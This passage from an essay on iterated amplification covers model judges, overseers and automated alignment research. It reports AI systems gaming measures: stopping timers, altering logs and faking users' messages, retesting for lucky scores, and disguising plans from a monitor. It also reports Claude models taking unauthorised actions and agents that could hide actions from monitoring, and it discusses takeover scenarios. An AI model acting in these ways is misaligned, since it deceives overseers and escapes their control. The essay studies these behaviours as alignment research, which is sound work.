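In the earlier example of the slow payment page, loading the address early (A) scored 0.6 on the timer, the odd order of database requests (B) scored 0.9, and stopping the timer (C) scored 1.0 but was useless. Suppose the amplified human would recommend A 90 percent of the time, B 9.9 percent and C 0.1 percent. The table gives rounded values.

| Training | A | B | C | Average true worth |
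|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.63 |
| Strong anchor (β = 0.1) | 31% | 68% | 2% | 0.79 |
| Weak anchor (β = 0.02) | under 0.1% | 40% | 60% | 0.36 |

The model mostly recommends the action she undervalued when the anchor is strong, and mostly cheats when it is weak. The developer can't use the timer score to choose β, because the score keeps rising as the anchor gets weaker. The anchor also rules out any action she would never recommend. If p(B) were zero, q(B) would be zero too, however well B worked.

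Hubinger considers two ways to finish such training. The developer can gradually reduce the weight of the reward to zero, so that the limit is HCH again. The usual argument for trusting HCH then still applies, but the model keeps only those lessons from the reward that HCH would have followed anyway. Alternatively, the developer can keep the reward and use imitation as a constraint, allowing the model to differ from HCH by no more than a fixed amount. This could make the model more capable, but its safety depends on how the developer measures the difference, because a change that is tiny by most measures, such as one character in a program, can delete a customer's data.

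Both versions weaken the argument from myopia during training, because rewarding a model for later success gives it an incentive to take later events into account. The reward also depends on what the human does with the answers, so the model has to learn to present information in a way she can use. That could make the model easier to oversee, or teach it to trick her.

### Learning from a reinforcement learner and discarding it

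A more elaborate proposal keeps the reward away from the question answerer. The developer trains two models together. One is an ordinary reinforcement learner, which tries to get good results while the amplified human watches for signs that it might do something catastrophic. The other is the question answerer M, which learns to imitate Amp(M) and to give the human the information she needs to predict what the reinforcement learner will do and what will happen next. After training, the developer discards the reinforcement learner and deploys only M.

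In the payment example, the reinforcement learner might discover the odd database order by trial and error. M would then be rewarded for telling the human enough to predict both the choice and the faster page. For example, M might explain that the order lets the database reuse data in memory. Once she understands this, she can recommend the order herself. The judge's limited foresight matters less here because another system has already tried the action.

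Hubinger thinks this method could be considerably easier to train competitively than other forms of amplification, since the reinforcement learner needs few restrictions. He compares M's task to distillation, which already works fairly well. But the developer has to train two models, and the final system is still limited to what HCH can do. If the reinforcement learner has a skill that nobody can explain, such as balancing a robot, that skill is lost when the learner is discarded.

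The main safety worry moves to the training period. A deceptive reinforcement learner could choose actions that influence what M learns, or escape the environment meant to contain it, before the developer discards it. M's myopia is also harder to guarantee, because M must predict a system that plans far ahead but must not start planning that way itself.

### Letting the question answerer build narrow tools

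A question answerer could design a separate controller for each job that it can't do itself, just as an engineer can write software that balances a robot without balancing it herself. In 2023 researchers led by NVIDIA had GPT-4 write reward functions for training simulated robots. These functions measure how well a robot is doing a task, so nobody has to explain how to do it. On 83 percent of 29 tasks, GPT-4's reward functions worked better than those written by human experts, and one simulated hand learned to spin a pen.

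Language models have since helped people program physical robots. In November 2025, Anthropic described an experiment in which two teams of its employees, none of them robotics experts, programmed a robot dog to fetch a ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

Some tools are simple enough for people to inspect. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, uses language models to propose programs and automatic tests to select among them. One of its programs assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres and recovers about 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity on average. Google preferred this program to a deep reinforcement learning solution partly because engineers could read and debug it.

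A trained controller is harder to read, and it may not share the properties that made the question answerer trustworthy. Hubinger calls this the problem of forwarding safety guarantees from a model to the models it creates. For example, a myopic answerer might design a controller that is not myopic. The developer also has to choose a reward for the controller, which brings back the risk that it finds an equivalent of stopping the timer. Such faults are easier to test for when the controller has a single narrow job. A developer can run a pen-spinning hand a million times in simulation before anybody relies on it, but can't do the same with a company's strategy.

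### Would many narrow systems be enough?

If a question answerer can supply a tool for every job, perhaps nobody needs a general-purpose agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people value AI systems for the services they provide, such as translating a text, driving a car or designing a spacecraft. No single service needs every skill. Customers as a whole also need new services, but developing those can itself be a service. Together, such systems could do everything a general agent could, without any one of them pursuing broad goals. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services.

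A narrow job can draw on broad knowledge. A translator benefits from knowing history, chemistry and psychology, but its job ends when the text is finished. Drexler also expected people to treat urgent decisions differently from slower ones. They might hand control to machines that react faster in markets and on battlefields, but they would have less reason to do so for strategic decisions, where speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice. Amplification could help them evaluate it. Christiano himself expected developers to train many systems with narrower skills, since this makes better use of a model's capacity, and he hoped they would use amplification for each.

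Developers have taken a somewhat different route. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, points out that training a separate system from scratch for every task would be extremely wasteful. Suppose automating each task that way costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but fifty tasks cost $50 trillion with separate systems and about $1.05 trillion with a general model. Developers may still compress the adapted models to make them cheaper to run. Compression makes sense for a translator but probably not for a chief executive, whose work benefits from very general abilities.

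General models change how developers would build Drexler's services more than they undermine the idea. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* applies the idea to language models and treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. A developer who uses amplification could build hundreds of products from one general model and spread the cost of careful ratings over them. But services that descend from the same model may share its faults. If training had taught the model to produce answers that please its judge, all of those products might do the same.

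Some people may also want an agent rather than a set of bounded services. One reader of Drexler's report objected that many people would pay for an agent that earns them money by any means, with hardly any supervision. Bounded services suit the productive economy better than they suit someone who only wants more money. Drexler concedes that agents built to maximise money pose particularly difficult problems. He also thinks that services might interact and together behave like a risky agent, and that somebody will probably build a general agent unless others actively prevent it.

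### Why short tasks may only postpone the difficulty

Barak and Edelman made the related argument, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, that AI systems will have an advantage over people mainly in short, well-defined tasks. Christiano agreed with much of this argument in a 2022 exchange. He thought that deliberately focusing on narrow tasks could delay serious alignment problems for a significant time, though not indefinitely.

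His example was an AI system that writes code for a business and has no special talent for long-term planning. The owner can judge the code by reading it and asking for explanations, or she can run it and see what users report in the first hour. She usually learns a lot from running it, and more when the AI is a better programmer than she is. But as with the attack detector, training on those reports also favours code that hides problems, even when the task is short, for example by altering the logs or faking users' messages.

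Suppose the owner discovers the tampering a month later and trains against it. She may get a system that doesn't tamper, or one that avoids only the tampering she would discover within a month. Christiano imagined that 95 percent of systems care only about the short term and 5 percent have long-term goals. If the 95 percent keep tampering and getting caught, training selects the 5 percent, which behave well for as long as that serves their goals. The owner then has a system that plans far ahead, although she wanted only an hour's work from it.

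Barak replied that a company would give each system its own concrete measure to improve, such as the delay on the company's website. People can understand a shorter delay even if they can't follow the code. Different systems would write, test and release the code, and the company could stop training them once they were in use.

Christiano liked the division of labour but doubted that it would be enough. The systems would argue about each other's work in front of people who understood it less than the systems did. He compared this to someone who knows nothing about software supervising the senior engineers who build Amazon, if those engineers cared only about looking good today. He thought that people get good work from experts because they build trust over long periods, and that a layperson has little chance of settling a dispute between two experts. An amplified judge would be better placed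 than a layperson to settle such a dispute, provided her helpers aren't also trying to look good today.

Another participant thought businesses would deal with the problem because tampering hurts their profits. Christiano replied that a business can usually make any problem it notices disappear by retraining the system for a while. He said this is cheaper than finding the cause but may only teach the system to hide the problem better.

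He put the chance of a significant problem with this kind of tampering at 40 percent if developers kept using roughly the techniques of the time, but called the number a wild guess. METR's discovery of altered timers shows that the short-term part of his story has already happened. No one yet knows whether training against such tricks produces systems with long-term goals.

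## What does this mean for using it in practice?

No leading developer has reported training its main models by full amplification, but several already use parts of it. They have models judge other models' work against written principles or rubrics. They use these judgments mainly to train models on tasks that no program can check, such as refusing dangerous requests, giving medical advice or writing fiction. For code and mathematics, developers still rely mainly on measured results, as with the reasoning models that learned from correct final answers.

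### Model judges in current training

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022. A model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model to give the rewritten answer straight away. Next, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices become the reward for reinforcement learning. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said one advantage was being able to show Congress the principles behind the company's model.

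The rewriting stage is close to one round of imitative amplification. A model with a principle and time to revise gives better answers than the same model alone, and training distils the improvement. But people only write the principles and don't help with individual answers. Anthropic still uses a version of this. When it published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said Claude uses the document to write training examples and rank possible responses.

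OpenAI described a similar method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. A model reads the relevant safety policy, reasons about a request and answers it. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answer. In a later stage, a judge model that can see the policy rates new answers. OpenAI reported that its models were better at resisting attempts to trick them and also refused fewer harmless requests.

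Developers also use model judges to improve general ability. Moonshot AI reported in July 2025 that its Kimi K2 model had compared pairs of its own answers to open-ended requests, using rubrics for qualities such as clarity. Moonshot kept training the judge on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that better judgement there would carry over to open-ended requests. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, learned general tasks from a model judge with a separate rubric for each prompt. Developers rarely publish how much such judges add on their own. Scale AI, which supplies training data, reported in 2025 that training with rubrics improved a model's score on a medical test by around 30 percent, compared with training on a judge's single overall rating.

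The nearest thing to an amplified human may be a person working with a critic model. In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to find bugs in code. For naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. People who used the critic wrote more complete critiques than people without it, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone.

All of these methods fall short of the full scheme. The judge usually gives a rating in one step or works through a fixed rubric, without dividing the question any further. People check at most a sample of the ratings. Developers don't usually make training myopic. Each generation of models helps to judge the next, which loosely repeats the process, but nobody designed the sequence to approach HCH.

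In late 2025 Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that production alignment training still relied heavily on people who review a model and adjust its training. He thought models were only then becoming capable enough for the more ambitious forms of assisted oversight to start working. There had also been little need for them, since people could still understand what a model had done by reading the record. They used model helpers mainly because the records were long.

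### Adviser, grader or overseer

An amplified system could serve as an adviser, answering questions while a person decides what to do. Its advice only has to lead to better decisions than the other advice that person could get, including advice from an agent trained on results, even if that agent is better at carrying out tasks. A company considering a foreign market could ask both systems and compare their reasons, and it can wait a day for a careful reply. However, the amplified system's advice could be slightly worse than the alternative for years without the company finding out. A persuasive adviser could also leave people more confident in a bad plan than they would have been alone.

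A grader scores work that no program can check, and the developer trains another model on the scores. It can be much worse at the task than the model it grades, provided its mistakes are random. Suppose it picks the better of two answers 70 percent of the time and errs at random on the rest. The difference between right and wrong choices is then 40 percentage points instead of 100, and the developer needs roughly

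1/0.4² ≈ 6

times as many comparisons to get equally strong evidence about a small difference in quality. She can pay for that. Systematic mistakes are worse because more comparisons only teach the model to exploit them, as happened with the gamed judges. The scores then rise while the work gets worse. A grader therefore needs to keep ahead of the model it grades in the particular respects in which that model is likely to cheat.

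When used as an overseer, the amplified system watches an agent that someone else trained on results and stops actions that look harmful. The agent keeps the skills it learned from results, including those nobody can explain. On the slow payment page, the overseer wouldn't need to understand why the odd order of database requests worked, only whether it could do damage. The overseer could allow that change and still stop the agent from tampering with the timer.

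This makes the performance loss much smaller, but the overseer has to be accurate on rare events. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day, ten of which are harmful. An overseer that catches 90 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 1 percent of the others will stop nine harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 168 hours to check one day's stopped actions. To reduce these to about 19 a day, the false alarm rate has to fall to 0.01 percent, and the overseer would still miss one harmful action a day.

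When an overseer fails, it may report nothing. After Claude models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic concluded that its pre-release audits had not warned it of such severe misalignment. It has since added similar tests, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. An overseer also can't judge actions it doesn't see. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. More capable helpers wouldn't have fixed this weakness, because it was in the records.

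### Research on alignment

An amplified system could also do alignment research, including work on better methods than amplification. In an essay on automating this research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets the target at AI systems that safely do all the thinking involved at least as well as the best human experts. This is much less than a developer would need to match every future rival. Carlsmith argues that if people could work out how to build a safe superintelligence by themselves, they could also do it with the help of such systems, and probably faster.

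He considers evaluation a major obstacle. Research that only has to raise a number is the easiest to judge. Experiments are somewhat harder, though people have a good record of judging them in other sciences. Conceptual work is harder still, since people can often do little more than think about it, and experts disagree about which of the existing work is any good. An automated researcher might cheat on a test, or produce an argument that nobody knows how to assess. If it were pursuing power, it might also sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. People usually have some reason to believe that a colleague is trying to do good work, but they may lack such evidence about an AI system.

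In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested research that aims to improve a measurable score. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to reduce it in a small open model.

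Each copy read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code. The rules banned training on the test questions and learning from a stronger model's answers. Each approved method was trained for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the trained model. The copies could read one another's results in a shared forum before trying again.

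The score on each test was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed,

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A method that raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 would close half the gap to 1.0. For each failure, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the results on three to five tests, so a method that left any one test unimproved scored zero overall.

The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

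#### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety. They had up to eight hours for each idea. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on average over several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20 percent. The best attempts were much closer, with Claude's best method doing 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

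Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results, whereas Claude's result was the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the model and passed the check for lost abilities. The agents were also cheap. At about $4 an hour each, five of them cost at most $960 for 48 hours, excluding model training, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

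The agents didn't need people to choose a direction. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and 30 without them, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that an experienced researcher would add more by choosing or building the tests than by suggesting methods. The result might differ for research where most of the work is deciding what to test.

Along with the improvements, all ten trained models became worse at following precise instructions, and five of them lost between 9.5 and 12 points. They still passed the check for lost abilities because it used too few questions to rule out a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. A developer who wanted to keep these losses small would need a larger test.

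#### Cheating and unmeasured failures

A later review of the agents' work found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26, an agent retested the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents wrote training data that imitated the tests or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of these attempts was among the methods the researchers reported. The transcripts were too long for one model to read at once, so the reviewers examined them in parts, a practical use of the kind of decomposition amplification requires. But the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and we don't know how much cheating the review missed.

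Chen and colleagues then had a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is encouraging for anyone who wants each model to help align a stronger one. However, the score came from simulated conversations that a model conducted and judged, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise that score. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would survive a lot of later training on other tasks.

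The experiment tests amplification only indirectly, because the agents searched for whatever raised a measured result and nobody trained them on the judgement of an amplified human. The experiment does show that automated researchers can already be useful when good tests exist. Amplification would matter more for failures that are too rare or too new to have a test, or that appear only after an agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on such failures than on capability, where feedback is easier to get.

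Cooperation between copies seems to have helped. Without the shared forum, the agents closed 17.1 percent of the gap for one failure, compared with 23.3 percent with it, though each figure comes from a single run. But another study described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. A team of copies may therefore behave worse than one copy, even if each copy behaves well on its own.

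Hubinger supports automating as much alignment research as possible, but he gives several reasons for people to keep working on the hardest problems themselves. Developers have to align the automated researcher first, which may require solving some of those problems. They also need to understand the problems well enough to judge its work, and in a race they may not have time if they leave everything to the end.

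### How competitive does it have to be?

An automated researcher that works at the level of a human expert could be valuable even if a rival is better at most other jobs. Kokotajlo imagined three contests that give an idea of when that ability would be enough. He judged amplification "decently date-competitive" but less competitive on cost and performance, though he called this a hot take meant to illustrate the distinctions.

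| Scenario | What decides the contest | Prospects for amplification on Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|
| FOOM: one system improves extremely fast and gives its owners a decisive lead | Mainly the date | Good, if it is capable enough to start the process |
| Gradual Economic Takeover: billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over decades | Cost and performance | Poor, because cheaper and better designs spread |
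| Final Conflict: powerful factions compete for almost a decade, mostly through strategy and propaganda | Mainly performance | Poor if rivals have more capable advisers |

The prospects in the last two rows follow from his general verdict, but he discussed amplification directly only for FOOM. He thought it would pass the threshold there. He expected cost to be only a minor problem, because a project so close to such a powerful system could attract enormous investment or government money before using the system.

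A reader disputed both parts of Kokotajlo's verdict. Amplification is supposed to produce a system that can do anything useful a human could do with a lot of time, and the reader saw no reason why such a system wouldn't perform very well. The date seemed less certain to the reader, because developers might first have to learn how to keep a trained model from acquiring its own aims. Kokotajlo replied that this problem would delay almost every other alignment method as well. He also thought a human with a lot of time would be substantially less capable than a full superintelligence, but the resulting system could help build something better.

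The reader agreed that amplification has a limit, since even a narrow system that predicts share prices might beat a human with unlimited time by finding causal relations that are very hard to notice. But he thought humanity would probably be out of danger if trillions of safe systems were at work, each able to do what a patient human could. On this view, amplification only has to be good enough to get those systems working before a stronger unaligned system does serious harm. That is a much easier standard to meet than general competitiveness, because amplification doesn't have to remain the best method.

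### A small tax or a ceiling

A small alignment tax makes each aligned system somewhat worse or more expensive than its unaligned rival. A ceiling means that the aligned system stops improving, and no amount of extra money or time lets it do what the rival can. A tax and a ceiling may be hard to tell apart at first. Suppose the rival can complete tasks that take a person ten hours, and that this length doubles every four months. An aligned system with a small tax always manages 80 percent of the rival's length, while one with a ceiling matches the rival until it reaches 40 hours and then stops improving.

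| Months from now | Unaligned benchmark | System with a 20 percent tax | System with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| 8 | 40 hours | 32 hours | 40 hours |
| 16 | 160 hours | 128 hours | 40 hours |
| 24 | 640 hours | 512 hours | 40 hours |

For the first eight months, the system with the ceiling looks better. After two years, it can do a sixteenth of what the benchmark can, while the taxed system is still only about six weeks behind. A developer who compared the two only on today's tasks could easily choose the wrong method.

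Amplification could both add costs and have a ceiling on its performance. A developer can pay for the helpers and the careful ratings, but concepts that people can't understand and good actions that no judge can foresee may limit performance however much she spends. How much a ceiling matters depends on the use. A ceiling at the level of the best human researchers would be ruinous for a general-purpose agent in a long economic contest, but might be quite acceptable for an automated alignment researcher. For an overseer, a ceiling limits how capable an agent it can supervise. If the developer keeps improving the agent past that point, the overseer will still approve actions, but its approval will be weaker evidence that they are good.

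### What developers have been willing to give up

Developers' decisions in 2026 give some idea of how large a tax they would accept. Anthropic's original scaling policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

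In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that under the revised policy it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The policy also includes promises that apply when the company can be confident that its competitors are taking similar precautions, and the July version kept the appendix on competitors. Anthropic therefore wanted to decide each time whether a delay was worth the loss, and to make binding promises only if its rivals bore the loss too.

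Leading developers did pause training within months. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents with unauthorised actions. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. Both companies had a specific fault to repair, so these pauses are weak evidence that they would accept a permanent disadvantage to prevent faults they had not seen.

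Anthropic's latest delay is more informative because no incident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. He called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and said the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

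A six-week delay is about as long as the lag that the 20 percent tax caused in the table, but the comparison is loose because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits. Comparisons with earlier delays must also account for faster progress. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months. But METR estimates that the company now improves its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did a year ago, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If that holds for other tasks, a six-week delay today forgoes about as much progress as a twelve-week delay did a year ago.

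Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. It also assesses whether major improvements to its algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before it uses them in training. As a result, the company might have to give up a better algorithm because people couldn't oversee the result, which is similar to the choice amplification would require.

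Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public, though one day's trading can't show what investors thought of the delay itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that responsible practices can also attract staff and customers, which pushes other companies to copy them. If Amodei is right, a developer recovers part of what it gives up by adopting these practices.

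Critics see less restraint. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes a dispute between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic's approach to AI legislation. Amodei listed sacrifices Anthropic had made, including strict filters against biological misuse and the delayed release of its Mythos model. Calvin's list included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on faster AI research and the abandoned commitment to pause. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can give up a lot for safety and still spend far more on staying ahead.

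Unlike a six-week delay, amplification would be a recurring expense. A developer would have to pay for amplified judgement in every generation of models, and a rival could save the money each time. Amodei now wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved accordingly. A rule like that would make rivals pay for safety too, and Anthropic's own policy offers firmer commitments when they do. It would help less if amplification has a ceiling, because requiring every developer to use adequate oversight can't make an amplified overseer understand a system that is beyond its ability.
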